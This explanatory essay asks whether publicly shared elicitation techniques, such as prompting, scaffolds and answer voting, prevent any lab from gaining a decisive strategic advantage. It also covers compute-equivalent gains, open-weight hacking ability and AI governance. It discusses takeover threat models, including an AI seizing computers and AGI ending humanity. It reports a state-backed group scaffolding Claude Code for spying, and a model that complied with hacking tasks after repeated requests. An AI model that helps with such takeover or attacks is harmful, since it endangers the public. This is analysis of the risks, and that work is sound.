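# Public spread of AI elicitation techniques and whether it prevents a decisive advantage

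## What elicitation techniques are and what a decisive advantage would be

An elicitation technique is a way of getting better performance from an already trained AI model. Most change the text people give the model or the software around it, not the model itself. They tend to be cheap, researchers publish many of them, and a technique found on one company's model often works on a rival's. Some people conclude that such gains cannot give any single company or country a decisive advantage. Others worry about the gains themselves because they can make every existing model more capable at once, with little notice. Still others think a laboratory with good secrets and enough computing power can gain a decisive advantage anyway.

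### Models, weights and prompts

A large language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a piece of text. It is a network of simple units, and each connection between them has a numerical strength, or weight. During training, the developer feeds the network a huge quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when a prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, reports that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

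A model's weights can stay fixed after training, and running the model to get an answer (inference) does not change them. The answer still varies because it depends on the input text as well as the weights. If θ is the weights and x is the input text, the model gives each candidate next word w a probability P(w | x, θ). Retraining changes θ, while prompting, which means choosing the input text so that the model does a task better, changes only x.

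A language model writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and adds each to the input it uses to predict the next. A model that must answer a sum immediately has only the question to work from, but if it first writes out the intermediate steps, it can also use those to predict the final number. Rewording the prompt so that the model writes out these steps can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing the model's weights.

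### "Let's think step by step"

The standard demonstration comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), in which Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 line, on arithmetic word problems. Given only the question, the model solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems and 10.4% of those in GSM8K, a harder grade-school set. When the researchers started its answer with "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7% of MultiArith and 40.7% of GSM8K.

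Compared with asking the question directly, the procedure added only a second call to the model and some extra text. In the first call, the researchers supplied the question and the phrase, and the model continued with a line of reasoning. In the second, they supplied all of that text followed by a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number.

Kojima and colleagues also tried fifteen other phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, which is about what the model scored with no phrase. The gain evidently came from getting the model to write out its reasoning, rather than from adding just any sentence. It also varied by task and model size. On a test of common sense the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and small models hardly benefited. Other researchers had already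 obtained such "chains of thought" by showing models worked examples. Kojima and colleagues showed that five words were enough, on a model that had been available to paying customers without anyone measuring this.

The figures are now out of date because newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to eight models, 25 times under each prompt. "Think step by step" raised the average scores of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by 2.9% and 3.1%, but lowered that of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 by 3.3%. Answers took 20 to 80% longer with the request.

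Written reasoning still improves language models' answers, even when asking for it seems to add little. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured the gain against two baselines. For one, they asked the model for its final answer alone, and for the other, they began the answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later, so that it had no room to reason. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second. The difference arose mostly because the model answered at length on 79% of the questions even when told to give only the answer. Ariel and colleagues add that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off. Users of these models therefore get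 written reasoning without having to know the technique.

### Scaffolds, and choosing among answers

A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps, or coordinates several copies of it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes several early scaffolds, including a simple one called Reflexion. After each attempt at a task, Reflexion gives the model a record of what it did and what happened, asks how it could have done better, and puts the reply into the prompt for the next attempt.

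LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is more elaborate. On a programming problem, it samples five possible next steps at each point, tries them out (for instance, by running the code), has the model reflect on the failures, and continues from the branches that look most promising. Every call to the model in such a scaffold is still a prompt, but a program writes the prompts, sends a great many of them, and can include outside information in them, such as test results.

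The other common approach is to generate several answers to the same question and pick one. This works because developers can run a model with some randomness, so repeated attempts differ. The simplest way to pick is by majority vote. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM 540B, a large Google model, solved 43.0% of GSM8K with step-by-step prompting and 70.1% when they took the most common answer from repeated attempts.

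Voting does not always help that much. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, ran a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on 100 GSM8K problems. A single answer was right on 58 problems and a vote among four was right on 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one of the sampled answers was right on 79. On many problems, then, the model produced a correct answer that lost the vote, and a better selection rule would have recovered some of these answers without any change to the weights.

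People combine these methods. LATS, for example, uses prompting, looping and selection. Davidson and colleagues use a wider term, "post-training enhancements", which also includes teaching a model to use tools and preparing better data for it. Those two usually require fine-tuning, which is brief extra training that changes the model's weights, so they go beyond elicitation in the strict sense.

### Compute-equivalent gain

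It isn't obvious whether a rise from 10% to 41% on one test is worth more than a rise from 60% to 70% on another. To compare such improvements, Davidson and colleagues convert each one into training compute, the computing power used to train a model. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, without the technique. C should be the least compute that can reach p.
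2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need in order to score p* without the technique.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique did as much for that test as a training run five times larger would have done.

The third step is difficult because no developer will train a new model just to find out how much compute it needs to reach p*. Davidson and colleagues instead looked for published results in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The larger model fell short of p*, so C′ must exceed its training compute, and the ratio of its training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

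Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question, is one elicitation technique. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights that was given some examples beat the 175-billion-weight version without any. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion word pieces, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per word piece, so the small model took about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train and the large one about 3.2 × 10²³. On these tests, the examples therefore improved the small model more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

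On mathematical problems, chain-of-thought (step-by-step) prompting improved the 62-billion-weight PaLM model more than scaling it up to 540 billion weights would have, which gives a gain of about 9. On HumanEval, a programming test, the older GPT-3.5 inside the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary few-shot prompting. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5.

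| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | above 9 on many tests | none | about 10 times |
| LATS agent | above 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | above 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | about 200 times |

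The one-time and running costs in the last two columns matter as much as the gain. Anyone who can use the model can use a technique that has no one-time cost. A running cost of eighty times the price of one answer is still small for someone who wants a single result, but very large for a company that serves millions of people.

These ratios are lower bounds on something close to the best case. They come from papers by other researchers, who had every reason to pick tests that made their methods look good, and where a test offered several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest. The ratios are also specific to particular tasks, as the spread for few-shot prompting shows.

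Even the lower bounds hold only if the developer trained the larger model well. Google had undertrained PaLM 540B for its size, which made it too easy to beat. Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with data from other, probably better-trained models, on tasks that involved less mathematics. They got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests, compared with the earlier estimate of above 9. The eighth test gave no meaningful estimate because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

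A huge ratio can also mean that more training does little to improve scores on the test. For a mathematics model with fine-tuning and majority voting, a fitted curve implied a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a sign that the curve was wrong. Some scaffolds let a model do things that no bare model can do, such as running chemistry experiments through laboratory equipment. C′ does not exist for these, so the measure cannot be applied to what may be the most important cases. The rows also cannot be multiplied together, since the second technique applied to a task probably adds less than it would alone.

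The models in the table are also old. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate for a later model, o1, with which OpenAI first made long written reasoning a product. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science. But o1's gain came partly from extra training and partly from longer thinking at the time of use. For a comparable pair of Anthropic models, Epoch AI estimated that the two contributed roughly equally, though it had little data. Written reasoning began as a technique users could apply by typing a prompt, but it now depends partly on training by the developer.

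### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Katja Grace gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with such an advantage might use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

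On Bostrom's account, a decisive advantage comes from the gap between the leading project and the next one. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in past technological races were a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. If capability rises sharply during such a lead, the leader may be out of reach before the second project gets going, but the lead is not decisive if the technology barely changes in that time. Published elicitation techniques are relevant because the spread of ideas between projects narrows the gap.

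The bar for a decisive advantage is very high. In a guest contribution to the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter, diegocaleiro, thought this too strict because a project might only have to overpower the world's armies, not most of its economy. Either way, compute-equivalent gains of 10 or 26 do not translate into productivity, because they measure how much extra training would yield the same improvement in a test score and do not directly measure what a laboratory could do with the better model.

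A commercial lead is far smaller than a decisive advantage. According to Kaliaperumal, no single model led in every area in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led by 15.4 points on a test of work in large code repositories, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led on command-line work. Leads like these win customers but do not let one company dictate terms to its rivals, still less to governments. The makers of a new technology usually sell it, so different owners could control different copies of an AI system. Grace argues that, with control divided this way, even a system whose copies together outdid the rest of humanity might give nobody a decisive advantage.

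A new elicitation technique can make two laboratories' models more capable without changing either laboratory's relative position. Suppose laboratories A and B have trained their best models with compute C_A and C_B, and the technique multiplies the effective compute of those models by g_A and g_B. The ratio between them changes from C_A/C_B to (g_A × C_A)/(g_B × C_B). If both laboratories get the technique at about the same time and it helps both by the same factor g, the ratio does not change, but each model now performs as if it had been trained with g times as much compute.

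Two claims about cheap, portable and public elicitation techniques can both be true. The first is that they leave actors' relative capabilities roughly unchanged, and so give no single actor a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that they raise what everyone's models can do, including dangerous things, and may do so before anyone has prepared for it.

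## The case that shared techniques give no one a decisive lead

The argument that progress spreads too widely for anyone to win outright is older than today's language models. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a critic of the argument, paraphrases what he had heard several people say. They thought it very unlikely that one project could "produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined". They expected continuous growth across many projects, which would get technology from each other through trade and theft. The leading project would have rivals "only slightly less powerful", and these would join forces against it.

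For elicitation techniques, the argument has four premises:

1. A technique is cheap to find, so several people can find it.
2. Its finders publish it, or other people can work it out, so it spreads.
3. It works on rivals' models, so the rivals gain too.
4. Several rivals are nearly equal, so together they can check a frontrunner.

### How far each premise holds

The claim that techniques are cheap to discover is the easiest to defend. Kojima and colleagues needed access to a commercial model, some standard tests and a list of phrases to try, and many other customers had the same access. Suppose ten laboratories are experimenting, and each has a one-in-five chance of finding a given technique in any three months. If one finds it, the chance that at least one of the other nine also finds it in those three months is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. These numbers are invented, and real laboratories don't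 search independently, since they read the same papers. But with that many people looking, a technique has to be quite hard to find for one laboratory to remain the only one that has it for long. An elaborate scaffold may be hard enough if getting it right takes thousands of expensive test runs.

Kokotajlo lists three ways in which a private innovation gets out: leaks, spies, and selling or using it in a way that makes it easy to copy. A prompt is especially vulnerable to all three because it is only a piece of text. Laboratories don't seem confident that they can keep secrets, either. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI companies have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already. A company can still hide a scaffold by running it on its own servers and selling only the answers. Competitors then learn that the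 result is possible, which helps them, but they have to rebuild the method themselves. Kokotajlo also accepts that refusing to sell a technology lowers its owner's income, which slows the owner's innovation.

This argument leaves open how long techniques take to spread. A technique ends up shared whether rivals copy it in a month or in three years, and the dispute over copying speed is about which is typical.

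The third premise, that a technique also works on rivals' models, is plausible because a prompt is ordinary language and can be entered into any model that accepts text. The balance between laboratories depends on whether the technique helps them equally. Kojima and colleagues found that small models hardly gained from "Let's think step by step", so a technique can be available to everyone and still favour whoever has the larger model.

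The premise that rivals are nearly equal doesn't follow from the other three, which concern the technique rather than the actors. If one actor is already far ahead, a technique that helps everyone equally leaves it far ahead. Evidence for a close race has to come from elsewhere, such as Kaliaperumal's finding that no single model led in every area in the summer of 2026.

Even nearly equal rivals have to act together to counter one that keeps its techniques secret. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, when other countries could have united against a country that kept all its inventions secret and refused to share their own with it. He doubts that AI companies could do this so easily.

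### Hanson and the thousands of small insights

Much of the optimistic view goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008 he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might do this and leave everyone else behind.

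Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and goes on improving until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a long head start with the most powerful invention of the century, and he planned to use his tools to make better ones. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling in time to see modern software would have helped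 Engelbart much. He argued that good tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

Scaffolds look a lot like Engelbart's tools. They make an existing resource more productive, people use them to write better software (including scaffolds), and new ones build on earlier ones. LATS, for instance, has the model reflect on its failures, much as Reflexion does.

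Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need inputs from one another. It is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. He thought the trend was encouraging. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

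Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this and the advantage that builds up from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also pointed out that several actors can use a good design, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs off them. In elicitation, a prompt or scaffold is a design that several actors can use, while the chips that run it are more like the computers.

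Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%.

Hanson later added an argument about scope. A firm can do well with a small, secret team, because one clever innovation may transform one product. A nation that stopped exchanging ideas with others would do itself great harm, because its wealth depends on a huge range of products and no single innovation matters much to the total. An AI that could do almost any job would have a similarly wide scope, so Hanson expected many teams in many firms to contribute to it, with none very far ahead.

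### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Most leading language models are now versions of a single design, the transformer, so an improvement to it is potentially useful to everyone who builds on it. Hanson therefore looks right on the point in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky that matters most for shared techniques. Yudkowsky doubted that an improvement to one AI design would be much use to another, because the designs varied so much. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then settle on one.

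Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on other questions. Hanson had high hopes for Cyc, a huge database of everyday facts entered by hand, but today's leading systems don't use it. He also thought that emulations, computer simulations of scanned human brains, would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, but they are still a distant prospect.

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's if someone knew the right program. Hanson gave hardware a larger role, and he was closer to the truth, since developers have needed enormous amounts of computing power. But this weakens the case that nobody can pull ahead, because a rival can't copy a data centre.

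It is harder to say who was right about the size of the steps. Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying human games. Hanson replied that one big gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common big gains are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. The prompt "Let's think step by step" doesn't settle it either, because it was a tiny discovery that nearly quadrupled one model's score on GSM8K. The question that started the debate, whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it leaves everyone behind, is still open.

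### The Industrial Revolution, only faster

People who hold the optimistic view now often cite Christiano. Kokotajlo heard him say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Hanson's view is similar. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, describes it as a chain of inventions by various people, in which gears lead to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway over decades or centuries. In Christiano's version, the same kind of process would take a few years.

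The Industrial Revolution gives reason to hope that techniques will spread. As Kokotajlo recalls it, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints and expertise out. He adds that a single AI project should leak less than an entire economy.

A faster pace can also shorten a lead. Kokotajlo came to accept this when he revisited his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the leading laboratory has kept 300 ideas secret from its nearest rival, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

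Kokotajlo also thinks that the lead needed for world domination gets shorter when everything moves faster. He suggests that about thirty years was enough during the Industrial Revolution, and that three would be enough at ten times the speed. In the example, the leader used to have a three-year lead when it needed thirty, and now has about 0.3 years when it needs three, so it is no closer to domination than before. This result depends on most of the new ideas being public. If the leader produces a large share of them and keeps them secret, its stock of secret ideas grows too, and its lead need not shrink.

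### The "no moat" memo

*We have no secret sauce* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) reports that Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, made a similar argument in a critique of the company's AI strategy, which he posted on an internal system in early April 2023. Colleagues shared it thousands of times, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May under the title "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

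Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while independent researchers overtook them both. In early March someone had leaked LLaMA, a language model made by Meta, and within a month outsiders had built capable models from it. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, quotes Sernau's claim that training and experimentation now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop" rather than a major research organisation. Sernau concluded that Google should learn from outsiders and work with them. He also warned that customers would not pay for a closed model when free ones were about as good.

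The memo is good evidence that some people inside a leading laboratory believed that techniques spread rapidly, but weaker evidence that they were right, since it was one engineer's opinion and Google's spokesperson would not comment on its content. Sernau was also writing about business competition rather than world domination, and about training open models cheaply rather than about prompts or scaffolds.

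The person with the laptop could improve LLaMA in an evening only because Meta had already trained it, which that person could not have done. More than three years later, the models that led Kaliaperumal's coding comparisons came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both keep their best weights private. Sernau saw how quickly outsiders can build on a shared model, but he seems to have underrated the advantage of training the next one.

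### A narrow conclusion and a broad one

People use these arguments to support the narrow conclusion that a particular technique gives nobody a lasting lead, and also the much stronger conclusion that nobody will gain a decisive lead by any means.

The difference shows up if the earlier formula, with C for training compute and g for the gain from a technique, gets one more term: s, the factor a laboratory gains from secret training methods and data. Laboratory A's advantage over laboratory B is then

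(C_A / C_B) × (s_A / s_B) × (g_A / g_B).

When a technique spreads and helps two laboratories equally, it doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose laboratory A has three times as much compute as laboratory B, and secret methods worth another factor of two. A is six times ahead before anyone finds the technique, and its lead is the same once everyone has it.

The narrow conclusion requires only that techniques take few resources to use, spread, and work on rivals' models. It would hold even if one laboratory dominated. Its weak point is that it rules out only a lasting lead, and the finder still has the technique to itself until others catch up. A few months of better coding agents probably don't matter much, but they could matter a great deal if the finder used them to make discoveries that its rivals couldn't copy, which is Yudkowsky's point about recursivity.

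The broad conclusion that no one gains a decisive lead depends on several further assumptions. Training methods would have to spread as easily as prompts, and no one could get far ahead in chips or money. It would also have to be impossible to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Rivals would have to notice a frontrunner in time and agree on how to respond. The case that one laboratory can still build a lead rests on rejecting these assumptions, above all that rivals will stay nearly equal, and it can succeed even if every prompt is public.

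Christiano himself allows exceptions to the broad conclusion. According to Kokotajlo's review, he agreed that a leading country could plausibly get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and he expected such leads to take less and less time to build if progress accelerates. He doubted that a company could get such a lead. A government can tax a whole economy to pay for one project, so it depends much less than a company does on selling what it discovers.

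A world without a single winner could still be very unequal. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best few AI systems, so that about ten "minds" decide almost everything. The broad conclusion would be true in that world if no company could defeat the others, but everyone outside those companies would have little say.

The remaining disputes are more about whether spreading techniques is safe than about who wins. People who want to publish techniques are trying to make the premise about spread true, and some of them, including Christiano, argue that using techniques early leaves less hidden capability to appear all at once. Others accept all four premises but still worry that a technique that spreads to every laboratory will also reach people who would use it to do harm.

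## The case that shared techniques raise everyone's capability without warning

A cheap, public technique that works on many models gives no laboratory a lasting lead, but it makes every laboratory's models more capable. The argument against relying on such techniques is that if some capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, the number of people who have them matters more than who is ahead.

### Yudkowsky's time limit

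In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. He argues in item 4 that people can't simply decide not to build it because, in the wording of MIRI's later edition, *AGI ruin*, "GPUs are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is constantly being improved and published". (GPUs are the chips that run most AI systems.) He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

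Even if the leading laboratory reaches a dangerous level of capability and behaves perfectly, hardware and published algorithms keep improving, so each later actor can reach that level with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the big actors hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Building only a weak, safe system doesn't help either, because someone else will build a stronger one.

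Yudkowsky thinks the world optimists hope for, with several nearly equal rivals, is the problem, because every additional actor is another chance for somebody to build a system they can't control. He concludes that whoever has AGI while few others do must use it for something powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is destroying all the GPUs in the world, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required and doesn't recommend. An actor who could do that would have something close to Bostrom's decisive advantage. On this view, the spread of techniques makes such an advantage harder to get but more necessary.

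In the comments under Yudkowsky's original post, a user called evhub dismissed item 4 as "just answering a particular bad plan", which another commenter thought overly dismissive. Item 4 does answer only one plan, that of everyone refraining from building AGI, but its premises are easier to accept than most of the essay. Someone who doubts that AGI would kill everyone can still believe that chips and published methods will give more and more people access to some dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen. The figures of two years and five actors are weaker, since Yudkowsky doesn't derive either.

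### Cheaper for everyone, and better for everyone

Yudkowsky was writing about building AGI, so his "knowledge of algorithms" includes training methods as well as prompts and scaffolds. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how better training methods and cheaper chips spread an ability from one actor to the next. Let f_t(i) be the performance of a model that someone trains in year t by spending i dollars on computing power. Efficiency improves over time, so

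f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i) for every i.

As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), a paper about the amount of data that AI systems need. The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

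Pilz and colleagues then imagine an ability, "Capability X", that a model gains once its performance passes some level. At first nobody can reach that level. As efficiency improves, a big investor reaches it, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then the actors still rank in the same order, with the big investor's models far better than the individual's, but all three have Capability X. If X is dangerous, the other two still have it despite the big investor's lead.

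Elicitation techniques can have the same two effects, but they act faster. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, an actor has to train a new model to benefit from a better method, which takes money, chips and time. An elicitation technique works on models that people already have. Once someone publishes it, everyone with access to a suitable model can use it without starting a training run that others might notice.

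### Gains that arrive after release

Most developers' safety procedures, and many of the laws that apply to them, are about models. The developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and releases it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call this approach "model-level governance". They argue that it works less well as more of the progress comes from what people do with a model after training. They call these improvements "non-model gains" and divide them into three main types:

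- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power on running the model.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- **Asset gain** comes from combining the model with something that few people have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or military hardware.

Elicitation techniques produce inference gains and systems gains. Asset gains don't spread in the same way, because a government can publish its prompts and still keep its data secret. Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from putting models in robots, from models that keep learning while in use, and from many AI systems interacting.

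Models can gain a lot from extra computing when they run. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that rated hacking tasks by how long they would take a human. When the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Goemans and colleagues cite recursive self-aggregation, a technique that uses extra computing and let a model with four billion weights perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.

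Their main example of a systems gain is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Google DeepMind also makes models, but several outside groups have since built their own systems for finding flaws. In autumn 2025 a group backed by the Chinese state built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for spying.

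Goemans and colleagues write that once people know the recipe for a scaffold, it "proliferates freely", unlike a proprietary model. A company can keep its weights on its own servers and refuse a customer, but anyone who reads a description of how to divide a task among several copies of a model can try it on whatever model they have. Building a complicated scaffold for the first time takes expertise and computing power for testing, but the people who copy it can skip most of that work.

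Shared techniques can raise capability without warning because a developer tests a model with the best techniques it knows at the time, and someone may later find a better one. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound. Goemans and colleagues add that developers can't predict everything users will build, and that scaffolds are harder to forecast than the effects of extra computing power. They propose continued monitoring and better forecasting. But they think most systems that people build on leading models don't extend what AI can do, and that standard tools and prompting methods are now so common that they hardly change the risk.

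Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their proposals would ask the companies that build systems on top of models to take on some responsibility, which would suit a company that makes models. But a philosopher with no such stake had already reached a similar conclusion about laws based on training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute:

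effective orders of magnitude = training orders of magnitude + 0.7 × inference orders of magnitude.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). That level of performance corresponds to more training compute than the thresholds of 10²⁵ that the European Union's AI Act sets and 10²⁶ that a US executive order set, even though the model's actual training compute is below both. A regulator who looks only at training runs wouldn't notice the change. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra inference compute doesn't help, so a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers were quickly finding ways to use more, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest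 reasoning model.

### Why open weights make a gain irreversible

If a new technique makes a closed model dangerous, its developer can still watch for people using the technique, ban them, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model on machines that nobody monitors. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

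Elicitation techniques make it harder to judge whether a model's weights are safe to release. A developer might publish the weights of a model that is harmless in every test, and two years later someone might publish a scaffold that makes the same weights useful for attacking power stations. No one can then recall either the weights or the scaffold. Either would be less of a problem alone, because the scaffold needs a capable model and the model was safe enough without it.

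Open-weight models are already quite capable. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, but the open models had improved. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, roughly matched a leading closed model from June, though neither got through the hardest network.

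Those gaps are well inside Yudkowsky's two years, though they are gaps in hacking ability, which falls far short of the ability to destroy the world. Hacking can still do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

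Ord argues that open models are less worrying if the most dangerous abilities require huge amounts of inference compute. Anyone who downloads the weights would still have to pay for that compute, which makes the models less useful to everyone, including criminals. The same applies to stolen weights. The expense would slow someone who wanted to run thousands of attacks at once, but it is less of an obstacle to a single attack. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt with GLM-5.2 that used 100 million tokens cost about $46. An attempt of the same length with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, although that model didn't get as far.

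Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, thinks it is too late to keep such abilities away from criminals. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Anthropic's Mythos on their own computer. He wants them to strengthen the defences of computer systems rather than rely on safeguards in the models. His argument is strongest for hacking, where defenders can repair the flaws, and would be less reassuring about biological weapons.

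### The objection that the base model sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that non-model gains don't change the risk much, because the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can do. They accept that the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If a weak model can't write a working attack, software that calls it a hundred times may still fail every time. The companies to watch would then still be the few that train the strongest models.

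They reply that a scaffold can matter without raising the maximum capability of AI systems. As the capabilities available to everyone improve, more actors can do dangerous things, even if the most capable systems still depend on the most capable models. They want to keep testing models and add to that testing.

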